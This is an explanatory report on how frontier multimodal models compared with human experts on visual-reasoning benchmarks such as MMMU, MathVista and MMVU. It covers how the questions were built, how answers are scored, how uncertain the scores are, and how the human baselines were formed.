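# Frontier multimodal models and human experts on visual-reasoning benchmarks: how large the gap was and how quickly it closed

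## What is a visual-reasoning benchmark, and what does a score on it mean?

A visual-reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions that require both an image and text to answer, with known answers and a fixed scoring rule. Researchers give the same questions to different multimodal models (language models that take text, images and sometimes video as input and answer in text) and compare how many each model gets right. On some benchmarks, they also test people. The best known of these is MMMU, the Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning benchmark (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), which has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects.

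This report measures progress from two early models, GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Both scored more than 20 percentage points below the middle human expert score on MMMU. By September 2026 the best models had passed the highest human score on a revised version of MMMU, although people still led by about 40 points on some newer tests of everyday visual inference. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how a model takes in an image, what the questions require and how noisy the scores are.

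### How a model takes in an image

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each encoded as a vector, or list of numbers. Designers of multimodal models need a way to turn an image into a similar sequence. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can work directly on a sequence of small image patches.

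*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives the usual sizes. The software cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values (768 for a colour picture, with three values per pixel) and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector. The network then treats the patch as it would a word. Patches also keep the computation manageable. A transformer compares every item in its sequence with every other item, so the picture's 50,176 individual pixels would need about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer, whereas 196 patches need fewer than 40,000.

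Multimodal models differ in how they pass image vectors to the language model. Among the open models that Yue and colleagues tested, LLaVA-1.5 uses a linear projection to map the output of a vision encoder into the space of the language model's word vectors. Fuyu projects the image patches into that space directly. BLIP-2 places a small set of trainable query vectors between a vision encoder and the language model. In each design, the language model then produces its answer from the picture and the question together. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus are proprietary, so the open models are only a guide to how they probably work.

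### What a single question demands

An accounting question from MMMU illustrates the work involved. The image is a company's adjusted trial balance, a table of accounts with debits in one column and credits in another. The test-taker must work out the retained earnings the company should report and choose from $17,800, $16,800, $15,550 and $12,280. Service revenue is $74,000 and the three expenses (insurance at $5,600, salaries at $24,000 and miscellaneous at $22,800) total $52,400, so net income is $21,600. Adding the opening retained earnings of $4,200 and subtracting dividends of $8,000 gives $17,800.

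Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning, and the trial-balance question requires all three. Perception here means getting the right number from the right row. The knowledge needed is the accounting rule (opening balance plus net income minus dividends) and which items, such as accounts payable, play no part in it. Reasoning means putting the steps in an order that leads to the answer. GPT-4V set out the rule and computed the net income correctly, but it misread the opening balance as $6,000, which is the figure for salaries payable, two rows higher in the table. Its answer, $19,600, was not among the options.

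Models also make errors that better perception of the image would not prevent. One art-history question shows Velázquez's *Las Meninas* and is about the painting's original location. GPT-4V identified the work and the painter but chose the Prado Museum instead of the correct answer, the study of King Philip IV.

Errors of perception and errors of knowledge are sometimes hard to separate, though. In computer science, diagrams of finite automata use a double circle to mark an accepting state. GPT-4V identified the double circles in one such diagram but failed to interpret them. Yue and colleagues classed errors of this sort as a lack of knowledge, though this one could also be called a misreading.

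An accuracy figure lumps all these failures together. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend tasks that isolate one cognitive faculty at a time, so that a wrong answer points to a particular weakness. MMMU's questions deliberately combine the skills to approximate the tasks that experts face, so someone has to read the model's working to find out why it failed.

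Older tests of image question-answering were quite different. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had online workers write three questions about each of 204,721 everyday photographs. The instructions asked for questions that a "smart robot" probably could not answer but any human easily could. The workers asked, for example, how many slices of pizza there are, or what colour a woman's eyes are. When other workers were asked how old a person would have to be to answer a sample of these questions, their average answer was 8.92 years, and they thought only 5.5% of the questions required an adult.

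People scored 83.30% on VQA, about 25 points above the best model in the paper, which scored 58.16%. The human score measures how far people agreed with one another, because an answer earned full marks if at least three of the workers who had seen the picture gave that same answer. A person who wrote "joyful" where others wrote "happy" could lose marks. MMMU's answers, by contrast, come mostly from exams and textbooks, so a person's answer can be plainly wrong.

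By the time MMMU appeared, a model called CogVLM had reached 85% on VQA-v2, a successor to VQA, and Yue and colleagues cited that result in arguing for harder questions. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) see the same pattern across the history of the field in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*. The field moved from tests of object recognition to questions about everyday scenes, and then to expert-level tests such as MMMU. The main cause each time was saturation, which occurs when top scores are so close to the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates models.

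### What goes into a score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model or a person answers correctly. Yue and colleagues weight every question equally, whatever its subject, so on MMMU's largest set of questions, Tech & Engineering (2,784 questions) counts almost three times as much toward the overall score as Humanities & Social Science (947).

Some correct answers come from luck. Chance level is the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% if every question has four options. For the 900 MMMU questions that people also answered, it is 22.1%, partly because about 6% of MMMU's questions are open-ended and have no options to guess from. A program that always picks the most frequent option in each subject gets 26.8%, so a score of 30% is little evidence of skill. If the scoring software finds no valid answer in a model's response to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option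 at random, so even a model that refuses to answer gets some marks.

Benchmarks usually have several sets of questions. MMMU has a development set of 150 questions, a validation set of 900 and a test set of 10,500. The validation answers are public, so anyone can score a model on that set. The test answers are not public, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, is still possible, because many of the questions in such tests come from exams, textbooks and web pages that may be in that data. The human experts answered only the validation questions, so comparisons between models and people on the original MMMU depend on the smaller, public set.

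A score also depends on how the researcher prompts the model. Yue and colleagues ran their main tests zero-shot, meaning that the model got no training on the benchmark and no worked examples before the question. For few-shot prompting, which does include worked examples, the development set supplies five per subject. A model may answer directly or first write out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, as GPT-4V did with the trial balance. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj point out that top scores are highly sensitive to this choice, so a difference between two published scores can come from the prompts as well as from the models.

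A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same questions as the model, under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a large sample of people does the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. MMMU's human figures come from a much smaller and more specialised group.

The gap is the human baseline minus the model's score, in percentage points. Raw gaps can mislead when benchmarks differ in how much a guesser scores, and for that reason it helps to have a normalised gap as well:

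normalised gap = (human baseline − model's score) / (human baseline − chance level)

Suppose people score 80%, a model scores 50% and guessing would score 20%. The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.5, so the model has covered half the distance from guessing to the human baseline. If guessing would score 50% instead, the same 30-point gap would give a normalised gap of 1, and the model would be doing no better than guessing.

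### How precise a score is

A different set of 900 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. What one would like to know is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the score on the benchmark is an estimate of it. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions, the standard error of that estimate is

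SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

GPT-4V scored 56.8% on MMMU's 900-question validation set. The standard error of that score is √(0.568 × 0.432 / 900) = 0.0165, or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on each side, or roughly 53.6% to 60.0%. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so at a similar accuracy, the test set's 10,500 questions would reduce it to about half a point.

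This makes small differences between models hard to interpret. When two models both score near 57% on 900 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is √(1.65² + 1.65²), or about 2.3 points, so a lead of less than about 4.6 points could be noise. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and a paired comparison removes the noise they share. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 1.7 points. Few leaderboards do this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

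A 20-point gap between a model and people is about twelve times the standard error of the model's score. The human baseline is also uncertain, but chance in which questions were chosen cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Miller found that when several questions share a passage of text, the true standard error can be three times as large as the formula gives. The formula also leaves out errors that adding more questions of the same kind would not reduce. Burnell and colleagues list several sources of uncertainty in a score, including poor prompts, tasks that fail to isolate the ability being tested, and contaminated data. A leaked question, for example, raises the score but barely changes the error bar.

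### Why compare models with experts?

The comparison with experts comes from a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that performs at least as well as people at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed rating systems by levels of performance and generality instead of asking whether or not they are AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, lists the performance thresholds: a "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at the 99th.

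Yue and colleagues built MMMU with "Expert AGI" in mind, because Morris and colleagues associate that level with machines that could begin to replace human labour in many industries. They used exam questions because the definition of Expert AGI refers to skilled adults, whom universities already test with college exams in each discipline. Earlier benchmarks had used such exams only in text form. Yue and colleagues argued that a test of expert ability should also include charts, scans and diagrams, since human experts work with them.

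The MMMU paper describes a strong score on the benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for Expert AGI, since college exams are only some of the tasks that such a system should handle. It also says that no direct mapping exists from an MMMU score to the 90th percentile of skilled adults. An accuracy of 85% might put a model ahead of nearly all skilled adults or behind half of them, depending on how those adults' own scores are spread out, and finding that out requires testing many of them. Burnell and colleagues propose calculating the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms.

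Even then, the result depends on who is in the sample. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. On a question about trial balances, either standard is easier to meet than the 90th percentile of people trained in accounting.

The claim that a high score is necessary is easier to defend, at least for a system meant to be expert in many fields. It is hard to say that a model performs like a top accountant if it regularly takes figures from the wrong row of a table, however well it can recite the rules. A low score on MMMU is therefore fairly good evidence against expert-level ability, but a high score isn't enough to establish it.

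## How are these benchmarks built?

For MMMU, students collected new questions from textbooks and websites. MathVista, a benchmark for visual mathematics, took most of its questions from older datasets. Some newer benchmarks contain only questions that leading models got wrong. Each method introduces different errors, some of which change the measured gap between people and models.

### How students assembled MMMU

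Yue and colleagues started from a list of common university majors and kept the subjects in which images regularly carry useful information. They ruled out law and linguistics, among others, because they could not find enough suitable questions with images. This left 30 subjects in six disciplines.

More than 50 university students, including some of the paper's co-authors, then collected questions in their own fields from major textbooks and online sources, and wrote new ones where necessary. To reduce contamination, Yue and colleagues told them to choose questions whose answers were not immediately available, such as those with answers in a separate document or at the end of the textbook. Scraping the page with the question is then less likely to capture the answer too, although the training data would still contain both if it included the whole textbook.

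The students gathered about 13,000 questions, which the team cleaned in three steps:

- Software flagged possible duplicates by comparing the wording of questions and the web addresses they came from, and the authors reviewed the flagged ones.
- Co-authors checked the questions for formatting problems and typos.
- The authors rated every question as very easy, easy, medium or hard, and removed the very easy ones, which were about 10% of the total.

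This left 11,550 questions. About 7% have more than one image, and in about 3% the answer options themselves include images.

None of these steps has a second person solve the question independently and compare the result with the key. If a textbook's answer is wrong, or a student copied it incorrectly, a check for typos can easily miss the mistake. Only 18% of the questions come with an explanation, so reviewers usually have no worked solution to check either.

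The way the team split the questions also affects the scores. The validation set has 30 questions from each subject, so all subjects count equally. In the test set, Science and Tech & Engineering make up half of the questions. Those were GPT-4V's two weakest disciplines, at 48.4% and 41.7%, which lowered its overall test score to 55.7%. Weighting the six disciplines equally would give 59.9%.

### How a program marks the answers

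Models often write several paragraphs before they reach an answer, so the scoring program has to find the answer in the response. Yue and colleagues wrote regular expressions (patterns that match strings of text) to pick out numbers and concluding phrases, and the program compares these with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer, it marks an open question wrong and picks an option at random for a multiple-choice one.

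The random pick only partly makes up for an unreadable response. Suppose the program can't read 10% of a model's responses, and 60% of those contain the right answer. The model loses 6 points and regains about 2.5 from random picks among four options, so its score is about 3.5 points too low. The problem was small for GPT-4V. Expert annotators examined 150 of its errors and attributed 1% to answer extraction and 3% to refusals to answer. A model with more unusual formatting could lose more.

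Anyone can rerun this kind of scoring and get nearly the same result (the random picks can differ). It also doesn't need a second model, whose mistakes would affect the score.

### MathVista: a benchmark made from other benchmarks

*MATHVISTA* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is designed to test mathematical reasoning across many kinds of images, from geometry diagrams and function plots to ordinary photographs. Its 6,141 questions come from 28 existing datasets and three new ones.

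Nine of the existing datasets were already about mathematics and supplied 2,666 questions. Lu and colleagues also reviewed over 70 general datasets of questions about images and chose 19. A simple filter kept 4,949 questions with numeric answers or with words that indicate a quantity. Some of these only looked mathematical, so three expert annotators labelled each one, and a majority vote decided whether it involved mathematical reasoning. Lu and colleagues allowed at most 400 questions from any one source and ended up with 2,739 from these 19 datasets.

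The annotators' majority vote determined only whether a question belonged in the benchmark. It did not check the answers, which came from the source datasets. Only the 736 new questions had their answers annotated independently by three reviewers, who disagreed on six and settled those by discussion. This is a much stronger check than anything in MMMU's cleaning, but it covers only 12% of MathVista. Lu and colleagues mention some further quality checks on the whole collection, but the answers to the other 88% depend mostly on how careful the builders of the older datasets were.

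Reusing datasets also makes contamination harder to control. Lu and colleagues published the answers to 1,000 questions, a subset called testmini, and withheld the answers to the other 5,141. But many of the withheld questions come from datasets that were already public. A developer who trained a model on one of those datasets may have given it the questions and answers without using MathVista itself. One of the new datasets avoided this problem for models available at the time, because its 107 questions are about scientific papers released in August 2023.

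Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj list several methods that researchers use to look for contamination afterwards in benchmarks of this generation. One is to search the training data for strings of words from the benchmark, but the developers of proprietary models rarely let outsiders do that. Another, TS-Guessing, needs only access to the model. The tester hides part of a question, such as a wrong option, and checks whether the model can fill it in. A model that reproduces an arbitrary wrong option word for word has probably seen the question before, but failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the model has not.

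The cap of 400 questions keeps any one source below 7% of the benchmark. But it doesn't balance the topics, because a topic with more datasets can contribute more questions. Geometry had four specialised datasets and could contribute up to 1,600 questions, while mathematical word problems had two and could contribute up to 800.

About 45% of MathVista's questions are free-form, with an integer, a decimal number or a list as the answer, so there are no options to guess from. Lu and colleagues replaced hand-written patterns with a language model, GPT-4, which extracts the short answer from each response. An ordinary program then puts that answer in a standard format and compares it with the key, so GPT-4 doesn't decide whether the answer is correct. In a trial on 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer with more than 99.5% accuracy. Even with no errors in a sample of that size, the true error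 rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

### AI2D, ChartQA and DocVQA

Developers often quote scores on three other benchmarks, with narrower subject matter, when they announce a new model. AI2D has multiple-choice questions about diagrams from school science, such as food webs and the water cycle. ChartQA has questions about charts, some written by people and the rest generated by a language model from written summaries of the charts. DocVQA has questions about scanned documents such as letters, forms and reports, and the answer is usually a piece of text on the page. The questions in all three need far less specialist knowledge than MMMU's, though reading a dense form or a crowded chart can be hard.

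With short free-form answers, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. The ChartQA score accepts a number within 5% of the one in the key. DocVQA uses a measure of how similar two strings are:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other) / (length of the longer string)

Any score below 0.5 counts as zero. If the key is "Philip Morris" and the model writes "Phillip Morris", one edit over 14 characters gives a score of 0.93, so a small misreading lowers the score only slightly. But a model that writes "twelve" where the key has "12" scores zero.

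*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) measured how often official scoring rejects good answers by having a language model review the answers marked wrong. On DocVQA, the reviewer accepted 19% to 46% of these answers, depending on the model tested, which would raise scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points. On the machine-generated part of ChartQA, it accepted only 0–4%. The correction was much larger on ST-VQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, where it would raise scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points.

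These corrections can only raise scores, because the reviewer did not review answers that the official scoring had accepted. It also received only text, so it could not check an answer against the image. Still, a correction of two or three points matters a lot when several models score within a few points of the maximum.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Builders of newer benchmarks often test their questions on leading models and discard any that are too easy. For Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, expert contributors wrote tasks that a model can solve only by working on the image, for example by cropping or enhancing it to find a detail. The team kept a task only if at least two of three top models failed it. The 1,204 tasks are spread almost evenly over five domains (science and engineering, medicine, finance, sports and general topics), whereas MMMU's test set is weighted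 unevenly.

For Scale Labs' *VISTA*, a benchmark of questions about single images, each contributor wrote tasks that one assigned model had to fail. The model also had to be unable to solve them without the image, a condition that MMMU's builders did not impose on individual questions. Reviewers then checked the reference answers, and other contributors wrote yes/no questions for grading responses. Of 1,200 tasks, 758 passed quality control. The others were often rejected for ambiguous prompts or problems with the reference answers, which suggests that benchmarks checked less carefully may contain many such faults. Scale Labs keeps the dataset private to limit contamination.

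Keeping only the tasks that models fail prevents a benchmark from being saturated at release, but it also tends to raise the share of tasks with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 tasks, 30 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the screening model can solve 70% of the sound ones. It fails 291 of the 970 sound tasks. On the 30 faulty tasks, nearly every response is marked wrong, including the correct ones. The builders would then keep 321 tasks, 30 of them faulty, which raises the error rate from 3% to more than 9%. Requiring two of three models to fail doesn't solve this, because all three could answer a faulty task correctly and still be marked wrong.

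A benchmark of questions about long documents provides some evidence for this effect. To find mistakes in its answer key, the revision *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) focused on questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, because annotation errors are more common among such questions. A builder who keeps only the questions that models fail is selecting similar ones. How many errors remain depends on the subsequent review, and the reviews at Scale Labs seem fairly thorough.

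Selection can also create a gap between people and models where there was none. For example, a person and a model might each solve 80% of the drafted tasks, with unrelated mistakes. If the builders keep only the tasks the model failed, the model scores zero on those responses, while the person still scores about 80%. Models that weren't used in the screening are affected less, but in the same direction if they have similar weaknesses. A large human lead on such a benchmark is therefore good evidence that people can do some things that models can't, but it doesn't reliably indicate how common those things are.

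### Scoring by a model judge

The answers in VisualToolBench and VISTA are too long and varied for a program to match against a key. Scale Labs instead gives each task a rubric, a list of conditions that a good response should meet, and has a language model decide whether the response meets them. VisualToolBench has 7,777 conditions, or between six and seven per task on average. A response passes only if it meets every condition marked as critical.

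VisualToolBench uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge. Scale Labs reports that the judge agrees with human annotators about 88% of the time, with more than 90% agreement on objective conditions and about 78% on subjective ones. Small errors add up when a response has to meet every critical condition. Suppose a task has four such conditions and the judge is right about each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. A response that meets all four would pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and one that misses a single condition would pass about 7% of the time. The errors therefore lower scores on the whole, and they lower strong models' scores more because those models give more correct responses that the judge can wrongly fail.

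*PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark in which models describe images in detail, uses an even stricter version. Each "must-right" condition gets 1 if the description meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and these results are multiplied together, so one failure gives the whole description a zero. This is meant to stop a model from making up for a serious factual error with a lot of correct detail. However, one mistake by the judge can also reduce the score to zero.

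For VISTA, Scale Labs uses three judges and takes the majority verdict. If each judge were right 88% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. The real improvement is probably smaller, because language models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

A judge might also favour models from its own developer. o4-mini is itself on the VisualToolBench leaderboard, and OpenAI's models held the top places in Scale Labs' first set of results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since taken first place with 44.8%, compared with 29.2% for GPT-5.4, so any such bias is not large enough to keep OpenAI in first place. People would need to mark the same responses to find out whether the bias exists.

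### How many questions are faulty?

A model can lose marks because a question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong or the grading is faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes these three problems in its examination of nine widely used benchmarks. Some of the wrong answer keys it found treated processes such as percentage growth or depreciation as linear, when the amount of change depends on the current value.

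Yue and colleagues give a first, rough figure for annotation errors in MMMU. Their annotators examined 150 GPT-4V errors and traced three of them (2%) to mistakes in the benchmark's own annotation. GPT-4V got about 44% of the test questions wrong, so this would mean faults in a little under 1% of all questions. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because the annotators examined only questions that GPT-4V had failed and so could not find cases where its answer matched an incorrect answer key. Most questions also had no explanation that might have revealed a mistake.

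A broader audit suggests a higher rate. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read each question, its reference answer and its scoring code, and looked for unclear instructions, technical problems and faulty grading. It called a fault "major" if even an expert could not reliably reach the accepted answer from the question alone.

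The audit included MMMU-Pro, a harder revision of MMMU. The agent found major faults in 62 of the 501 MMMU-Pro questions it inspected (12.4%) and minor faults in another 38. The rate of major faults was about half the rate for the audit's 37 multimodal benchmarks (24.7%) and about five times the rate for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions without images, where the agent flagged 5 of 198.

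In one faulty question, test-takers see a painting and must choose what kind of place it was made for. The answer key lists "royal palace", but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, a fresco in the Dominican convent of San Marco in Florence, so the correct option is "religious institution". A human reviewer confirmed the mistake. A test-taker who guesses is therefore more likely to get the mark than one who recognises the painting and knows its history. The question's label, "validation_Design_15", suggests that it comes from the original MMMU's validation set, which the human experts answered.

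The 12.4% includes unclear questions and grading faults as well as wrong answer keys. The agent also makes mistakes. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings from 12 benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% held for MMMU-Pro, about 9% of its questions would have a serious fault. This estimate is rough because few of the 56 findings can have come from any one benchmark, and the agent probably missed some faults.

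Faults like these lower the highest score a test-taker can get without luck. If 9% of the questions rejected the best answer, a test-taker who knew everything would score about 91%, plus any points gained by luck. This hardly mattered when GPT-4V scored 56.8% on MMMU, because most of the answers marked wrong were actually wrong. When a model scores near 90%, faulty questions may account for a large share of its remaining errors. Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and average scores rose by 9.9%. They did not recalculate any scores for MMMU-Pro.

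Wrong answer keys affect people as well as models, so they don't automatically widen or narrow the gap. But a model that has seen the key can score higher on faulty questions than an expert who answers correctly. For example, a person who knows Fra Angelico will choose "religious institution", while a model whose training data included the question may have learned the key's wrong answer, "royal palace".

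## Who were the human experts, and how were they tested?

The human scores on MMMU come from 90 final-year college students. Yue and colleagues chose three students for each of the 30 subjects, and each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. The students could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. Yue and colleagues report scores of 76.2% for the "worst" experts, 82.6% for the "medium" ones and 88.6% for the "best".

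"Expert" here means someone near the end of an undergraduate degree. That suits MMMU's college-level questions but fits the usual meaning of the word less well, particularly in Health & Medicine, where some questions show X-rays, MRI scans or tissue samples that a hospital would give to a doctor with years of further training.

The first version of the paper, from November 2023, had no human scores. Yue and colleagues added them in June 2024, after the release of GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus.

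| Discipline | Students | Questions | Worst | Medium | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art & Design | 12 | 120 | 80.8% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Business | 15 | 150 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Science | 15 | 150 | 78.0% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Health & Medicine | 15 | 150 | 73.3% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Humanities & Social Science | 12 | 120 | 74.2% | 85.0% | 89.2% |
| Tech & Engineering | 21 | 210 | 74.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
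| All | 90 | 900 | 76.2% | 82.6% | 88.6% |

Even with their textbooks, the medium group missed about one question in six. Faulty questions, like the one about Fra Angelico's fresco, probably account for some of these misses. The table is weaker evidence of which disciplines are hardest for people. The medium group did 7.2 points better in Business than in Health & Medicine, but with 150 questions in each, the standard error of that difference is about 4.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

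### Who is the "best" expert?

The 88.6% that Yue and colleagues report for "the Best human expert" must combine the scores of 30 people, because each student answered the questions in only one subject.

Their description of the study does not explain how they formed the three groups. They most likely ranked the three students in each subject, then pooled the 30 top scorers, the 30 middle scorers and the 30 lowest. Later data support this. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives estimated scores by subject for 577 of the 900 questions. The lowest group never scores above the medium group in any subject, and the top group scores at least as high as the medium group in 27 of the 30. The three exceptions could have arisen because the ranking used all 30 questions in a subject, while the later data cover only some of them.

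If this is how the groups were formed, luck plays a large part in the "best" and "worst" scores. Three students of exactly equal ability would still get different scores on 30 questions, and one of them would come top. The following calculation, which is not in either paper, estimates how far apart they would be. Suppose every student has an 82.6% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the other questions. The standard error of one student's score is then

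√(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) = 0.069

or 6.9 percentage points. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of three independent scores is on average 0.85 standard errors above the mean, and the lowest is the same distance below it. The best and worst of three equally able students would therefore be about 5.9 points either side of 82.6%, at 88.5% and 76.7%. The reported scores are 88.6% and 76.2%. Luck alone could produce almost the whole spread.

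This is an upper limit on the effect of luck, because the three students in a subject answered the same questions, and a question easy enough for everyone to get right doesn't create any difference between their scores. If every student were certain to answer 20 of the 30 questions correctly and had a 48% chance on each of the other ten, the average score would still be about 82.6%, but the standard error would fall to 5.3 points, and the best and worst scores would be 4.5 points either side of the average. Luck would then explain about 9 of the 12.4 points between the reported scores. The rest would require the students' true abilities to vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

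In that second case, the 30 top scorers really would be better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. If each took a new test of 30 different questions, they would keep about half of their lead and score around 85% or 86%. If all the students were equally able, their lead would disappear.

The label "best" also makes such a score sound rarer than it is. Even if the test measured ability perfectly, the best of three people picked at random would on average be at the 75th percentile of the group they came from, well below the 90th percentile that Morris and colleagues require of an "Expert" system.

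The medium score is much more reliable. Each of the 90 students belongs to exactly one of the three groups, so averaging the group scores gives the mean for all the students, which is 82.4%, almost identical to the medium score of 82.6%. Either figure is a fair estimate of how a typical final-year student does on these questions with a textbook available.

### Scores for a test that nobody took

MMMU-Pro, the harder revision of MMMU, gives most questions ten answer options instead of four. It also has a version in which the whole question appears in a screenshot or photograph. The human scores listed for both versions, 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4%, are estimates based on the students' earlier answers to MMMU. Yue and colleagues did not test people on either version because they judged a new human study too slow and expensive.

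Their estimate covers the 577 questions that MMMU-Pro shares with the original validation set, which is a third of its 1,730 questions. The students in the original study had to write out their working, and the estimate depends on whether they did:

- If a student gave a written solution, Yue and colleagues assume that the extra options would have changed nothing. A right answer stays right and a wrong answer stays wrong.
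- If a student gave no solution, they treat the answer as a guess and replace it with a random pick from the longer list of options.

In the medium group, the students gave written solutions for 532 of the 577 questions and got 462 of those right. They also got 12 of the other 45 right, for a total of 474, or 82.1%. Replacing those 45 answers with guesses among ten options leaves about four right, which lowers the total to 466, or 80.8%. (The formula in the paper's appendix doesn't actually use a one-in-ten chance. It uses the share of answers without a solution, which is 7.8% for this group, but the difference amounts to only about one question.)

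Treating answers without a solution as guesses seems reasonable for the medium group, who got 27% of them right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the top group got 20 of 45 right, or 44%, so some of those students probably knew the answer and didn't write out their reasoning. The method removes most of the marks for these correct answers, so its estimate for the top group is somewhat too low.

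The assumption about written solutions has the opposite effect. It is safest for calculations, because a student who works out a retained-earnings figure of $17,800 will look for that number however many others are on the list. It is less safe when a student has to compare options, such as when choosing the most likely diagnosis from a scan. An additional plausible diagnosis could mislead someone who correctly rejected the original three wrong ones.

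The human scores on MMMU-Pro are estimates, which matters when comparing people with models. Yue and colleagues directly measured a 10.7-point drop in GPT-4o's score when the number of options rose from about four to ten, but the 1.3-point drop in the medium human score follows from their assumptions. Some of the extra gap between people and models on MMMU-Pro could disappear if people took the ten-option test. The same is true of the screenshot version, for which the paper uses the same human scores on the grounds that people are good at reading text and images together. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that relying on estimates "introduces potential biases" in the human figures.

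### MathVista's human score is not an expert score

MathVista's human score of 60.3% comes from a very different group, workers whom Lu and colleagues recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers needed a high-school diploma, a satisfactory record on earlier tasks and correct answers to some qualification examples. Each had 20 minutes to answer five questions.

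Some of MathVista's questions draw on college courses, and others on figures from research papers. A worker who hasn't studied mathematics since school would find many of these hard, and four minutes leaves little time to relearn the material. The low score therefore doesn't mean that mathematicians would get 40% of the questions wrong. It also doesn't show that MathVista is harder than MMMU, because the people who took the two tests had very different training.

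Lu and colleagues call the result "human performance" and do not claim that the workers were experts. Listing the MathVista and MMMU scores side by side under the heading "human" is therefore misleading. GPT-4V had already passed the Mechanical Turk workers on algebraic reasoning and on questions about tables and function plots, but that is weak evidence of how it compares with people who use algebra in their work.

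A group like this is the right one to test for some purposes. A high-school diploma roughly meets the minimum education required by Burnell and colleagues' standard, but people who do small paid tasks online are unlikely to be as demographically representative as the standard requires.

### How much do the conditions matter?

The human score on MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, changed considerably with the test conditions. In *MMVU*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues drew 120 questions from the test set, 30 from each of four disciplines. Three graduate students (in biology, anaesthesiology and East Asian literature) and two of the paper's authors answered them.

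In the first phase, the participants had three and a half hours and no outside help, and they averaged 49.7%. In the second, they could use textbooks and the internet to review the answers they were unsure about, and their average rose to 86.8%. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, which is 17 points above the first average and 20 points below the second, so whether it beats the human experts depends on which score is used.

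The participants answered questions far outside their fields, which helps explain the size of the increase. None of the three graduate students was an engineer, for instance, but a quarter of the questions were about engineering. Books and web searches help most when someone lacks the basic knowledge for a question, so the increase would probably be smaller for people tested in their own subject, as the MMMU students were.

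Time was also short in the first phase. Participants had three and a half hours for 120 questions, or 1 minute and 45 seconds each, and watching a video once would take about half of that, since the benchmark's videos last 51 seconds on average. When Zhao and colleagues had people check the benchmark's questions before release, each check took 4 minutes and 12 seconds on average. The second phase gave participants another chance to think about difficult questions as well as access to reference material, so the books and the internet can't account for all of the 37 points.

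The 86.8% is based on 120 questions, so its standard error could be as much as 3 points. The two authors may also have seen some of the questions before, since the paper's authors helped to write and check them. The paper lists five participants but describes the 49.7% as an average over four, without explaining the difference.

The conditions on MMMU fell between those of the two phases, since students had their textbooks but no internet. No one has published scores for the same students without books or with web access. Because the students worked in their own subjects, either change would probably shift their scores by much less than 37 points, but even 5 or 6 points would match the gap between the medium and best scores.

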